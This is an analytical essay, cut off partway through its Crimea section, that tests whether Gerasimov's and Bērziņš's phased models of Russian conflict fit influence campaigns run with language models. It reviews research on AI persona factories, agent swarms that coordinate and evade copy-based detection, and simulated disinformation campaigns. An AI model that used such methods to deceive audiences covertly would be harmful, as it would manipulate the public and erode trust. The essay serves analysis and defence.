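# Russia's "Gerasimov doctrine" and AI-enabled persuasion: whether the phased model transfers, and where it fails

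## Gerasimov's article and the phased model built on it

The "Gerasimov doctrine" is a Western name for a Russian account of modern conflict, in which a state puts political, economic and informational pressure on its opponent long before it uses armed force, and may never need to use it. The name comes from General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, who published an article in February 2013 on the changing character of war. Russia has no official doctrine of that name. Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russian security, coined the phrase in 2014 as the title of a blog post, and has since disowned it.

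The phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" stuck because it came with a simple picture of how an influence operation works. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a population believes or does, usually with its source hidden. In this picture, a campaign moves from hidden preparation to discontent and open crisis, and troops arrive late. Campaigners can now hand much of the writing, translating and conversing to language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. The question is whether the old sequence also describes these new campaigns, and whether they can achieve victory with fewer resources, as the older picture suggested. The answer depends largely on what the Russian texts contain, and they are less systematic than most people who use the label suppose.

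### What Gerasimov published

Gerasimov was speaking to officers and military scholars. He gives a yearly address to Russia's Academy of Military Science, and Thomas (2019), in *Russian Military Thought*, reviews seven of these addresses, from 2013 to 2019. The first was published on 27 February 2013 in the Military-Industrial Courier, a newspaper that Galeotti (2018) implies is dull and little read. As the article's English title, "The Value of Science in Foresight", suggests, Gerasimov wanted military scientists to work out what future wars would look like and what the army should prepare for.

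Gerasimov starts from the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in North Africa at the end of 2010. He suggests that these events may be typical of war in this century and hold lessons for soldiers, though he concedes it would be easiest to say they were not wars. His reason is that a thriving state can fall within months or even days into armed conflict, foreign intervention and civil war.

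In the passage that made the article famous, Gerasimov writes that the "rules of war" have changed and that non-military means have in many cases proved more effective than weapons. His non-military measures are political, economic, informational and humanitarian. They work together with the "protest potential of the population", meaning the readiness of people with grievances to act on them. Concealed military action, for instance by special forces, supplements both. Open force enters "only at a certain stage", often under the name of peacekeeping, and mainly to secure the final success. The English wording is by Robert Coalson, a journalist at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, whose translation of the main passages HuffPost carried.

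That passage is a small part of the article. Gerasimov devotes much more space to high-precision weapons, air and space defence, the protection of Russian territory against saboteurs, the legal basis for sending troops abroad, and the poor condition of Russian military science, which he compares unfavourably with that of the late 1930s. He writes only briefly about information, saying that the information space offers wide possibilities for reducing an enemy's fighting potential and pointing to North Africa, where information networks had been used to influence both state structures and the population. He also mentions artificial intelligence, but only as machinery and never in connection with persuasion. He expects battlefields full of walking, crawling, jumping and flying robots, and he asks how Russia should fight an enemy who has them.

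Near the end of his article, Gerasimov quotes the Soviet strategist Aleksandr Svechin, who held that every war is a unique case that needs its own logic "and not the application of some template". Gerasimov adds that this is still correct, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use his article as a template.

Few people outside Russia noticed the article for more than a year. In early 2014 Russia seized Crimea, and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. Coalson came across the article that June and was struck by how closely it matched what he had been watching in Ukraine, where Russian politicians, journalists, courts, state companies and nominally independent organisations seemed to be working from the same instructions. In July Galeotti posted Coalson's partial translation on his blog, In Moscow's Shadows, with a commentary. He called the post "The 'Gerasimov Doctrine' and Russian Non-Linear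 War" because, he recalls, he needed a "snappy title" (quoted in Automatic Ballpoint, *There is no 'new way of war'*, 2018).

Western readers came to the article after Crimea, when they already knew the outcome, which largely explains why many took it for the plan. *Russia's Armed Forces Under Gerasimov, the Man Without a Doctrine*, an article on the Russia-watching site Riddle, describes the belief that Gerasimov had laid out a blueprint for Ukraine as an error of "almost mythic proportions". Specialists still dispute whether he was setting out Russian intentions or describing what he thought the West was doing.

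### Six stages and a ratio

The phased model first appeared as a chart in Gerasimov's article. Charles Bartles, an analyst at the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, translated the chart in *Getting Gerasimov Right* (2015). It shows the role of non-military methods in resolving conflicts between states, with six stages running from left to right and the measures listed beneath them. Many measures span more than one stage, so their placement below is approximate.

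| Stage | Non-military measures | Military measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Covert origin | A political opposition forms; the state builds coalitions and unions | Strategic deterrence |
| 2. Strains | Political and diplomatic pressure; economic sanctions | Strategic deterrence continues |
| 3. Initial conflicting actions | Opposition forces begin to act; diplomatic relations break down; economic blockade | Strategic deployment of troops |
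| 4. Crisis | Pressure and opposition activity continue; the economy moves onto a war footing | Military operations |
| 5. Resolution | Search for ways to settle the conflict; change of military and political leadership | Operations give way to peacekeeping |
| 6. Re-establishment of peace | Measures to reduce tension | Peacekeeping |

The covert origin is partly visible, because outsiders can usually see that an opposition exists, though they may not see who is helping it or why. By the time of the strains, the dispute is public, because governments apply sanctions and diplomatic pressure openly. During the initial conflicting actions, people inside the country have to act for the first time, and the state that wants the conflict begins to move its forces. The crisis is the peak, when open fighting may start.

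The purpose of the earlier stages becomes clear only in the resolution stage, where the most notable measure is a change of the country's military and political leadership. A state that can bring this about has won, whether or not its troops fought a battle. The last stage, the re-establishment of peace, may be long. Peacekeepers stay, and the two sides work to lower the tension that the earlier stages raised.

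Information conflict runs through every stage of Gerasimov's chart, from the covert origin to the re-establishment of peace. In his scheme, persuasion therefore begins before there is an organised opposition to support, continues alongside sanctions and military force, and is still needed after the fighting ends to make the new leadership acceptable.

The chart also gives a 4:1 ratio of non-military to military measures, which is the most quoted part of the article. The ratio compares measures, not spending or numbers of people. Gerasimov did not explain how he arrived at it or which conflicts he had in mind, so it is best read as a statement of emphasis. Even specialists have misreported it. *Russia's New Generation Warfare in Ukraine* (Bērziņš, 2014), a policy paper for Latvia's National Defence Academy, summarises Gerasimov's views in a table that gives the ratio as four armed civilians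 to one soldier.

Bartles points out that the non-military measures in the 4:1 ratio of non-military to military measures include sanctions, broken diplomatic ties and political pressure. Western governments tend to think of these as ways of avoiding a war, whereas the Russian military counts them as part of one. Most of the non-military share is therefore a state's economic and diplomatic power, and citing 4:1 as a measure of the power of propaganda wrongly credits propaganda with the effects of measures such as embargoes.

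### Bērziņš's eight phases

A second, longer version of the phased model goes back to two other Russian officers, S. G. Chekinov, a reserve colonel, and S. A. Bogdanov, a retired lieutenant-general. In *Russias New Way of War 2020 Chekinov Bogdanov*, Thomas (2021) counts 13 articles that they wrote for the Russian journal *Military Thought* between 2010 and 2017. One of these, *The Nature and Content of a New-Generation War* (2013), surveys what the Russian military press had published that year and gives their own view of future wars. They used "new-generation war" to mean conflict that relies first on information, psychological and other non-military pressure. They did not keep the term; Thomas notes that their later survey of the types of 21st-century war uses "new-type war" 12 times and never uses "new-generation war". They have published nothing since 2017, and nobody has explained why.

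Jānis Bērziņš, who directs the Center for Security and Strategic Research at the Latvian academy, turned their argument into a sequence. He did it in April 2014, within weeks of the annexation of Crimea, and for a practical reason: he wanted to tell the Latvian government what it might face. His eight phases, shortened, are these:

1. The attacker uses information, psychological, ideological, diplomatic and economic measures to create political, economic and military conditions in its own favour.
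2. Special operations mislead the target's political and military leaders. The attacker leaks false data, orders and instructions through diplomats, the media and senior government and military bodies.
3. The attacker intimidates, deceives and bribes officials and officers so that they abandon their duties.
4. Propaganda raises discontent among the population. Bands of Russian militants arrive, and subversion escalates.
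5. The attacker imposes no-fly zones and blockades, and private military companies work closely with armed opposition units.
6. Military action begins, after reconnaissance and subversion on a large scale.
7. Information operations, electronic warfare and continuous air attack combine with high-precision weapons.
8. Special forces find the enemy units that survive, artillery and missiles destroy them, and ground and airborne troops clear the remaining points of resistance.

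The phased model is a reconstruction. In *The Theory and Practice of New Generation Warfare*, Bērziņš (2020) writes that the Russian military "never openly published something similar" to a phasing model of the kind familiar from American planning. He derives one from the Russian literature and from what Russia did in Ukraine and Syria.

Bērziņš's own account of Syria gives the phased model rather weak support. Russia sent no unmarked soldiers there, used no bands of pro-Russian militants and held no exercises on the border. It began in the autumn of 2015 with bombers and long-range cruise missiles, which belong somewhere near the seventh phase. More than 18,500 sorties did not decide the war, and Russia came to rely on ground troops: Syrian units under Russian officers, Russian special forces and mercenaries from the Wagner group. Bērziņš allows that Russia could in theory start in any of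 the eight phases. He still sees a cumulative sequence in both wars, although the evidence for it is much clearer in Ukraine.

In his 2013 article, Gerasimov describes the foreign intervention in Libya as including a no-fly zone, a sea blockade, and private military contractors who worked closely with the armed opposition. The fifth phase of the model consists of the same three items in the same order. At least one phase of what is taken to be a Russian method is therefore also Gerasimov's description of an intervention by other countries.

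Bērziņš groups the eight phases into three tiers: the first three, the fourth and fifth, and the last three. The first four involve little fighting, and military action begins in earnest in the fifth. In his model, the attacker moves to a new phase only when the earlier ones have achieved concrete results, so a defender who holds firm early should never face the later ones. In 2014 he judged that Latvia was already in the first phase. His evidence included Russian passports for residents without Latvian citizenship, support for a referendum to make Russian the second official language, and a survey that asked people near the eastern border how they would regard a Ukrainian scenario at home. He expected Russia to stop at the fifth phase if it went that far, because nothing up to that point would clearly trigger Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an armed attack on one member counts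 as an attack on all.

Gerasimov's six stages and Bērziņš's eight phases are easy to confuse, but they do not correspond. Gerasimov's stages follow a conflict through to its settlement, with political activity throughout and force concentrated in the middle. Bērziņš's phases follow an attacker's actions, and half of them are military or close to it. They end with troops clearing the last strongpoints, though in 2020 he added peacekeeping to the final phase. "Phase four" is the crisis in Gerasimov's chart but destabilising propaganda in Bērziņš's list, so "the phases" is ambiguous unless a writer specifies whose.

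### Reflexive control

The second of Bērziņš's phases, misleading the leaders, draws on reflexive control, an older Soviet idea of feeding an opponent selected information so that he freely chooses what the sender wants. Soviet scientists began this work in the late 1950s, partly to find ways around a technology race they expected to lose to the United States. Vladimir Lefebvre modeled military decision-making in three parts: one simulated his own side's decisions, one simulated the adversary, and the third made the actual decision. He concluded that a side that understood how its adversary reasoned could supply the premises and let the adversary draw the conclusion.

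A general might stage a false threat to the enemy's flank just before an attack. The enemy commander is still loyal to his own side and has no orders to move his reserves, but he reasons sensibly from what he can see and sends them to the flank, which weakens the place where the real attack will fall.

That separates reflexive control from ordinary propaganda. The target does not have to like the sender, or even know that there is one. But the sender needs a good model of how a particular person or staff makes decisions, which is harder to develop than a slogan. Bērziņš also distinguishes a destructive form, in which the sender does not care what the opponent chooses and tries to paralyse the opponent's decision-making.

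How well it works is hard to say. In 2014 Bērziņš took Crimea as a sign that the art was "alive and well in the Kremlin", because Russia had correctly judged the likely behaviour of three audiences: Crimea's Russian-speaking majority, the Ukrainian government, and NATO and the EU. Those correct judgements are suggestive, but they do not show that any piece of information caused any decision. A government may do what its opponent hoped for because it has few other options, and Ukraine had very few in March 2014. By 2020 Bērziņš conceded that Western analysts remain sceptical, and his main argument for the idea had become that it forces its users to study their enemy closely.

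### What the model takes for granted

Crimea is also the main evidence for the claim that this way of fighting requires few military resources. By Bērziņš's figures, Russia used fewer than 10,000 assault troops against 16,000 Ukrainian military personnel. Russia's heaviest vehicle was a wheeled armoured carrier. All 190 Ukrainian bases surrendered within three weeks, which he attributes to broken morale, meaning that soldiers and civilians were no longer willing to resist.

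In Bērziņš's account of Crimea, Russian troops first blocked the Ukrainians in their bases. Psychological warfare, intimidation, bribery and propaganda on the internet and in the media followed, as what he calls the second operational phase. Persuasion may well have spared both sides a fight, but it worked on soldiers who were already surrounded, which is not quite the order one would expect from either version of the model. In 2020 Bērziņš called Crimea a unique case. Russia had spent years subsidising schools, health care and cultural institutions there, and a large part of the population was ethnically Russian. In Donetsk and Luhansk, where Russia financed and supported local armed groups, it had to use violence.

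For the sequence to deliver what it promises, several things have to be true of the people and the state at the other end. Gerasimov, Chekinov and Bogdanov, and Bērziņš mostly take them as given:

1. **People can be frightened, exhausted, divided or bribed.** The third of Bērziņš's phases needs officers who will leave their posts out of fear or for money, and the fourth needs a population that pressure can split. More generally, morale has to be something that an outsider can lower.

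2. **Discontent can turn into action.** Gerasimov's "protest potential" is a stock of grievances. It helps the attacker only if people go out into the street, join a militia or refuse an order. A shift in what they tell a pollster is not enough.

3. **The opposing state reacts slowly.** Several bodies have to recognise the threat, agree on what it is and obtain the authority to act, and the delay that results is institutional friction. Bērziņš gives Latvia as an example. Its army had no mandate to intervene in internal affairs, so an invasion disguised as a local militia would have been a matter for the police. An order to fight had to come from the president and parliament, who might hesitate, or whose message might never get through.

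4. **Early non-military work makes later force cheaper or unnecessary.** This is a claim about causes. It isn't enough for the pressure to come before the troops. It has to do some of the work that the troops would otherwise have had to do.

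## The case for using the phases as a template for AI-enabled campaigns

None of these four conditions requires Russia to have a doctrine. An analyst can accept that Galeotti's label was a mistake, and that Bērziņš had to assemble his eight phases from Russian articles and two wars, and still find the sequence useful as a template. A template only has to put the work of a campaign in order, so that an analyst who finds one part has some idea what to expect next.

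Computer security specialists already work this way. They describe a break-in as a "kill chain", a series of steps the attacker must complete, and look for the step that is easiest to block. The chain is useful even if the attacker has never seen it. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues applied the idea to propaganda written by language models. They say a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a means of distributing the text, and an audience whose beliefs the text can change. A defender can intervene at any of these four points.

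Gerasimov's six stages run from hidden preparation to peacekeeping, and information conflict continues through all of them. The case for applying the stages to AI-enabled influence operations, which use generative AI for some of their work, starts from that information conflict. Until recently, it took a great many people to write and translate material and run false accounts. A state that can hand this labour to machines can prepare campaigns in more countries at once and wait longer for a result. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once headed the US National Security Agency, describes an efficiency, speed and scale "that we've never seen before".

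### Early forecasts

The argument predates the tools it now relies on. Maddox (2019) linked Gerasimov's name to AI in *Russia's disinformation doctrine, rewritten by Artificial Intelligence*, three years before chatbots reached the general public. Maddox knew that Galeotti regretted the label "Gerasimov doctrine" and that Western analysts thought Gerasimov's remarks lacked the authority of a doctrine.

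Most of the technical work that followed divided campaigns into stages without borrowing Gerasimov's. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns* in two parts. The first compares a disinformation campaign to digital marketing with a malicious purpose. Operators study the audience, build accounts and groups to carry the message, produce content, amplify it, and argue with real users. In the last stage they change people's minds or move them to act. In the second part, CSET forecast that bots paired with human operators might soon imitate people online and troll targets with messages written for each one. It also recommended an early-warning system, the practical use a template of stages is supposed to have.

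Goldstein and colleagues, who had held a workshop with 30 specialists in October 2021, made more specific forecasts in January 2023. They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists and to favour firms that run influence campaigns for hire. They also expected personal conversation by chatbot to become a new tactic. They thought campaigns would be harder to discover because a model can word each message differently, and investigators had often caught earlier campaigns by spotting the same text pasted into many accounts. They called their task "inherently speculative", and one unknown they listed was when the public would get easy-to-use tools for generating text. Chatbots have since provided those tools.

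### What each stage asked of people

The table sets Gerasimov's six stages against the labour they required and the share of it that generative AI can now take on.

| Gerasimov's stage | What people had to do | What generative AI can now do | What still needs people or a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Covert origin | Study the target society; run false identities; find and support an opposition; bribe officials | Summarise public debate; write in local languages; keep many invented people in character | Judge which grievance matters; supply money, contacts and credibility; pay the bribe |
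| 2. Strains | Argue the state's case abroad; negotiate; apply sanctions | Adapt the argument to each audience; answer critics at once | Conduct diplomacy; impose sanctions; make threats that others believe |
| 3. Initial conflicting actions | Organise protests and armed groups; break off relations; deploy troops | Draft appeals; reply to people who hesitate | Lead a crowd; turn up in the street; enforce a blockade; move troops |
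| 4. Crisis | Fight; run a war economy; explain events to the public | Produce accounts, images and video of events at speed | Command and fight; hold territory; keep factories and supplies going |
| 5. Resolution | Negotiate a settlement; replace the leadership; win acceptance for it | Explain and promote the settlement | Make binding promises; install and protect new leaders |
| 6. Re-establishment of peace | Keep the peace; govern; reduce tension | Keep up a message for months; answer complaints | Patrol; administer; rebuild |

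The covert origin phase gains the most from AI, because much of its work was reading, writing and pretending to be someone else, and language models do all three. Bribery also belongs in this phase, although it comes from the third of Bērziņš's eight phases and does not appear in Gerasimov's chart. A model can write to an official, but the official has to believe that the money is real and that the sender can protect him.

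In the second stage, the strains, persuasion matters less than a government's power to act. AI can invent a thousand people to argue that an embargo is just, but only a government can impose one. AI therefore takes over only part of the non-military share in Gerasimov's 4:1 ratio of non-military to military measures.

Initial conflicting actions are the hardest stage for the template's supporters, because "protest potential" now has to turn into protest. People join a risky gathering partly because they know and trust someone who is going. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) study how AI-run campaigns might develop in Mali and Ethiopia and conclude that effective operations still depend on local networks. In their account, people supply strategic judgement, cultural knowledge, access to accounts and the credibility of an established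 identity, while AI supplies volume, translation and variety. They therefore expect human-machine teams well before fully autonomous campaigns.

Once the crisis begins, AI is mostly used to describe and justify what soldiers do. It may be more useful in the resolution phase, when a new leadership needs public acceptance. Software is well suited to months of messaging, but messaging will not hold a settlement together if the government behind it breaks its promises or the peacekeepers leave.

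This supports a narrower claim than that AI can run a Gerasimov-style campaign. AI makes the first stage much less dependent on staff and helps with communication in the other five, but it doesn't change the role of money, force and authority. A supporter can accept these limits and still value the template, because the first stage, the covert origin, is the one an analyst most wants to recognise, as it leaves the most time to respond.

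### Fluent text in any language

The rest of the argument depends on three technical changes, and the evidence for them is uneven. Greater fluency is the best established. Foreign propagandists used to give themselves away with odd phrasing and a poor grasp of local culture, and Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to fix both. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) cites an experiment on election disinformation in which human judges could tell AI text from human text only 42 per cent of the time.

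Models do not write equally well in every language. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report large and uneven gaps between how models perform in English and in African languages, and point out that a grammatical sentence may still miss the political and historical context that would make it persuasive. These gaps offer only limited protection, because automated moderation and fact-checking also tend to work badly in languages that models write badly for lack of data.

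### Personas that stay in character

A persona is an invented identity with its own opinions and manner of speaking. Human staff find it tiring to keep many personas distinct, and a covert origin phase that lasts months or years multiplies the work.

Łukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, tested whether small language models could argue in assigned personas on hardware that an individual could buy. Three of his four models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without the developer seeing how they are used. The fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google ships with Chrome. He wrote eight personas, including an aggressive, sarcastic far-right one and an empathetic moderate. Each model used each persona to respond to 180 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. It replied once to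 the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind, where it had to argue with another commenter. This produced 11,520 replies.

Qwen, one of the four models, also served as the judge. It scored each persona's style, tone and political stance from 1 to 5, and the average was the persona's "fidelity". Median fidelity was between 4.1 and 4.3. No model refused any request. The choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model, which suggests that restricting any one model would achieve little. Arguing also made the personas more extreme. Among the far-left and far-right ones, the share of replies that counted as extreme rose from 42–64 per cent, depending on the model, to 69–85 per cent.

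Olejnik demonstrated that cheap, private equipment can produce political replies in character and grade them without a human reader. He did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone, and no person checked the scores. He also tested consistency across topics, whereas the case for the template depends on consistency across months. Each reply was written separately, in English, with a target length of about 300 characters, and the models did not have to stay consistent with a long history of their own replies. A lasting persona would need a memory, which Olejnik lists among the parts of a complete system.

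The rest of the "factory" is a forecast, and Olejnik calls his statements about real-world use projections. In 2025 he judged that people were still approving the content that software posted. He expected semi-autonomous systems in the near term, with people still choosing the targets and tactics, and fully autonomous ones in the medium term. He also noted a weakness in his result. Real people digress and contradict themselves, so an account that never does may be easier to identify as fake.

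### Groups of agents that adapt

An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also takes actions, such as searching or sending messages. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of such agents with five properties. The agents have lasting identities and memories. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying tone and content, and they adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond. They need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

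The article names five advances that could make swarms effective:

- Agents can coordinate with less central command.
- They can map social networks and find receptive communities.
- They can imitate people well enough to escape detectors that look for copied behaviour.
- They can try many versions of a message and keep the ones that work.
- They can stay active around the clock for as long as the operator likes.

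The last two matter most to the phased model. In Bērziņš's eight phases, an attacker moves to the next phase only when the earlier ones have brought results. An attacker who constantly measures how a campaign is being received would at least have the information for that decision.

The *Science* article reports no experiment. It draws on earlier work for the components, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call its claims about the harm that swarms would do to democracy "conditional".

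Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, provide some direct evidence on coordination. They told ten agents to promote a candidate and a hashtag in a simulated social network with 40 other agents acting as ordinary users. When the ten knew only their goal, 82 per cent of their re-shares were of one another's posts. When they also knew who their teammates were, the figure rose to 96 per cent. Adding regular meetings to review results and vote on strategy did not raise it further (94 per cent). The agents seem to need very little direction to act as a team. But the extra coordination did not bring them a more varied audience, and the simulation was very small, with only 50 agents.

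Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues propose four levels for classifying real campaigns. At the first, people use AI to write or translate. At the second, people direct a set of coordinated personas. At the third, groups of agents adjust messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. They find no clear evidence, as of October 2026, that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and Jonas Kunst worked on both swarm papers, and Olejnik co-wrote the later one, so their agreement about how these campaigns will develop is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

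### Stages drawn afterwards

Anyone can divide a long campaign into stages once it is over. Every campaign has a beginning and an end, and an analyst who knows the outcome can usually find earlier events that led to it and call them "preparation". The number of stages seems to depend on the analyst. Gerasimov has six, Bērziņš has eight, and *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses ten for a simulated campaign. If all of these fit, an analyst can't learn very much from any of them.

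The schemes agree in places. CSET and *IO Factory* both put studying the audience and building accounts before amplification. That is partly because a post must exist before anyone can amplify it, and the same order would hold for ordinary advertising. Gerasimov's chart is less obvious where it links the hidden work to open pressure, then action by an opposition, then force, then a change of leadership. The case for using it as a template depends on whether those links hold.

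AI also makes the phases harder to apply. Campaigns may have moved in stages partly because staff were scarce and had to be moved from one task to the next. If agents are cheap enough, an operator can study, write, amplify and argue at the same time, without stopping. The round-the-clock presence described in the *Science* article sounds more like a permanent condition than a first stage.

The supporters' best reply is to drop the claim that the phases fit and argue instead that they predict. A template is useful if it lets an analyst forecast what will come next and roughly when. *IO Factory* illustrates how specific such forecasts can be, since each phase before the last has a condition for moving on, such as a finished narrative or a set level of reach. The software enforces the sequence, so the simulation cannot show that real campaigns follow it. Even with the order fixed, the timing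 of the effect varied. Simulated opinion moved most during content production in a campaign about Russia and edible insects, and most during amplification in one against public institutions. Olejnik and colleagues say that these results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

### A prediction about order and timing

To test the order, an analyst needs events that outsiders can date. Four will do:

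1. A covert network of false accounts begins to support a domestic opposition.
2. The sponsoring state applies open diplomatic or economic pressure.
3. The opposition takes organised action offline.
4. The sponsor or its proxies begin military operations.

The template predicts that whichever of these events occur will occur in this order. Four events can fall in 24 orders, so if the order were random, a campaign that included all four would match the prediction about 4 per cent of the time. Doing better than chance is too easy a test, because governments usually threaten before they fight. The template has to predict the order more accurately than the simple assumption that disputes escalate.

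A stricter test compares timing across countries that have come under open pressure from the same state. If the template holds, organised opposition should follow within, say, twelve months more often where a covert network was already at work than in similar countries where investigators looked for a network and found none. Gerasimov's chart gives no durations, so the twelve months is arbitrary, but the analyst has to fix the period before looking at the outcomes. The count must also include campaigns that stopped early, because leaving out every campaign that came to nothing would make the template appear to work every time.

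If AI mainly saves labour in the covert origin phase, the gap between the first false accounts and the first open pressure should be shorter than in the same state's earlier campaigns. The later gaps should stay about the same because they depend on crowds, diplomats and troops. Supporters of the template have to commit to a prediction about the first gap, because the *Science* article suggests that agents could shorten the preparation by learning quickly or let it run for years because they never tire.

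A little evidence suggests that starting early matters. In the simulations in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), opinions settled within relatively few rounds, and agents that arrived later needed much larger numbers to shift them. That fits a template in which the hidden work comes first, although both the agents and their audience were simulated.

Some findings would count against the template outright. The four events might regularly occur together, or in no stable order. Networks of false accounts might be so common that their presence wouldn't help predict which countries will see unrest. Or the accounts might usually appear after the sanctions or the troops, in which case their operators are commenting on a crisis that someone else has already created.

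## The case that there is no doctrine to copy

Russia's own wars are a natural test of an order of events that analysts drew from Russian texts. Specialists who reject the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" expect the test to fail. They argue that Gerasimov was describing what he believed Western governments did to other countries, that he denied there could be a general model of war, and that armed force decided the outcome of the wars Russia actually fought. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone who accepts that Gerasimov was writing about Western governments may still think Russia copied the methods he described.

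### What Gerasimov thought the West was doing

Galeotti withdrew his label in *Foreign Policy* in March 2018, under the title "I'm Sorry for Creating the 'Gerasimov Doctrine'". He recalls that his original blog post had already called the phrase "a placeholder" and denied it was a doctrine. Sokov (2025) quotes the central passage of the retraction in *Russian Hybrid (New Generation) Warfare in the Time of a Systemic Political-Military Transition*. Galeotti argues there that the Russians honestly but wrongly blamed Washington for the Arab Spring and the "colour revolutions", popular movements that changed the governments of Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. He writes that Gerasimov was working out "how to fight, not promote, such uprisings at home".

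Gerasimov had recent reasons to worry about them. In 2011 Russia abstained when the UN Security Council voted on a no-fly zone over Libya. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, objected in public, but President Dmitry Medvedev had the final say. Britain and France then bombed Muammar Gaddafi's ground forces, and his government fell. Later that year large crowds protested in Moscow and other Russian cities, and Sokov says Russian analysts blamed Western influence for those protests too.

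Writing in Riddle, Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military, adds a domestic motive. The armed forces were spending trillions of roubles a year, while the threat that worried the Kremlin was largely political. Gerasimov's article, he argues, connected that threat to the military's spending. Fridman (2019), in *On the "Gerasimov Doctrine"*, makes a similar argument. By the end of the 2000s, he writes, Russia's political leaders increasingly believed that a country could win conflicts without its army, and the generals had to explain why they still needed new weapons. He cites Bartles, who thought Gerasimov chose the Military-Industrial Courier to reach senior politicians. On this reading, Gerasimov used the 4:1 ratio of non-military to military measures to warn about other countries' methods and to ask for military funding.

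Galeotti writes in *The Gerasimov Doctrine* (Berlin Policy Journal) that a doctrine, in Russian usage, is a foundational view of the wars the country expects to fight and how it plans to win them, and that it determines which weapons the state buys and how many soldiers it recruits. Gerasimov's article did none of that. Fridman doubts that the ideas were Gerasimov's and traces them to Chekinov and Bogdanov.

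This is a convincing account of the article, since Gerasimov begins with the Arab Spring and uses Libya as an example. The critics' agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Fridman and Sokov both rely on Galeotti's retraction. But Russia may still have had a use for the methods. Sokov thinks the Russian military studied what it took to be an American approach and adopted the parts it found useful, without giving the result an official name. Johnson (2019), in *General Gerasimov on the Vectors of the Development of Military Strategy*, points out that Russian leaders present nearly everything Russia does as defensive. The defensive wording of a Russian text is therefore weak evidence of defensive intentions.

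### Whether Gerasimov believed in a general model

Gerasimov ended his 2013 article with Svechin's warning against templates, and his later writing suggests that he meant it. In "The World on the Brink of War", published in March 2017, he wrote that it was "too early" to treat "hybrid warfare" as an established category. *How Moscow Understands War and Military Strategy* (Monaghan, 2020) reports that he also acknowledged that Russia's official documents contain no definition of war. Some Russian scholars defined war by armed conflict, and others wanted to include economic and informational struggle. The General Staff is unlikely to have settled on six stages of war while its scholars still disagreed about how to define war.

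Still, the chart Gerasimov published weakens this denial. It has six named stages, which makes it a generalisation whatever he thinks of templates. Sokov says it is a misconception that Gerasimov was prescribing the stages, but he also thinks the scheme could apply to any conflict involving great powers.

Russia's conduct is a better argument against a general model than Svechin's writings. Galeotti describes Moscow's approach as "opportunistic, fragmented, and often contradictory", and thinks most of the initiative for its interference in the West comes from individual agents. Sokov finds much the same in Russia's operations elsewhere. Most aimed to rescue a friendly government, and Moscow had to improvise because it could rarely know in advance which one would need rescuing. The first of Gerasimov's six stages, covert origin, makes sense mainly for a state that has already chosen its target.

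### Gerasimov's speech of March 2019

On 2 March 2019 Gerasimov addressed the Academy of Military Science, and many Western commentators took the speech for a new version of his supposed doctrine. The *New York Times* reported that he was pitching "information" operations as a form of war. Despite its title, the Jamestown Foundation's *A New Version of the 'Gerasimov Doctrine'?*, by the Russian defence analyst Pavel Felgenhauer, argued that it was misleading to link Gerasimov with hybrid tactics at all, because he is a tank general who believes in massed armour, heavy guns, missiles and air power. Stefanovich (2019), in the *Moscow Times*, objected that there could be no "Gerasimov Doctrine 2.0" because there had never been a first one.

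Johnson's review for the NATO Defense College finds in the speech a distinction that the 2013 chart leaves vague. Below the level of open war, political, economic and informational measures lead, and military force backs them. Once war begins, the armed forces play the "decisive role", and non-military measures create favourable conditions. If the 4:1 ratio of non-military to military measures still held in 2019, it applied only to confrontations short of war.

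In Monaghan's summary, Gerasimov treated non-military measures as separate activities with their own strategies and resources, which the military should coordinate but not direct. The chart therefore covers the work of several organisations, each with its own plans, rather than a single staff's plan.

Fridman complains that journalists focused on one short paragraph about information and ignored the rest, including a "strategy of limited actions". This strategy, based on Russia's experience in Syria, called for a mobile, self-sufficient force, built around one branch of the military, that could protect Russian interests abroad. Fridman took it as a serious plan for intervention around the world, though he quotes another analyst, Roger McDermott, who thought Russia's economic and military weaknesses ruled that out. Gerasimov did, however, discuss information. By Johnson's account, he said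 that the information domain allows hidden, long-range action on a country's population, and he called work on this the most important task of military science.

Gerasimov wrote in 2016 that the role of the armed forces was "only growing", and in 2017 that armed struggle remained the main characteristic of war. Kseniya Kirillova, who writes on Russian propaganda and foreign policy for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says that he "changed tack" in 2019 and turned from hybrid methods to preparation for war, but his earlier statements make that doubtful. Johnson found nothing startling in the speech, and most of its themes were already in Russia's 2014 military doctrine.

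Russia's arms purchases support a similar conclusion. Kofman counts close to 500 tactical aircraft, more than 600 helicopters and 13 brigades of Iskander missiles since 2011, and says that roughly half the defence budget went on procurement, modernisation and research. These purchases show the military's priorities but not necessarily the state's, because other agencies paid for much of the propaganda and subversion from their own budgets.

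### Crimea and Donbas

To judge whether force was decisive, an analyst needs to know when the troops arrived and what they added. Sokov's study is the most useful guide. He counts an operation as hybrid warfare only if it includes a military component, and he finds four Russian examples: Ukraine in 2014, Syria, the Sahel region of Africa, and nuclear threats against NATO since 2022. Because every case has a military component, the study can show what force contributed but not how often persuasion succeeds without it.

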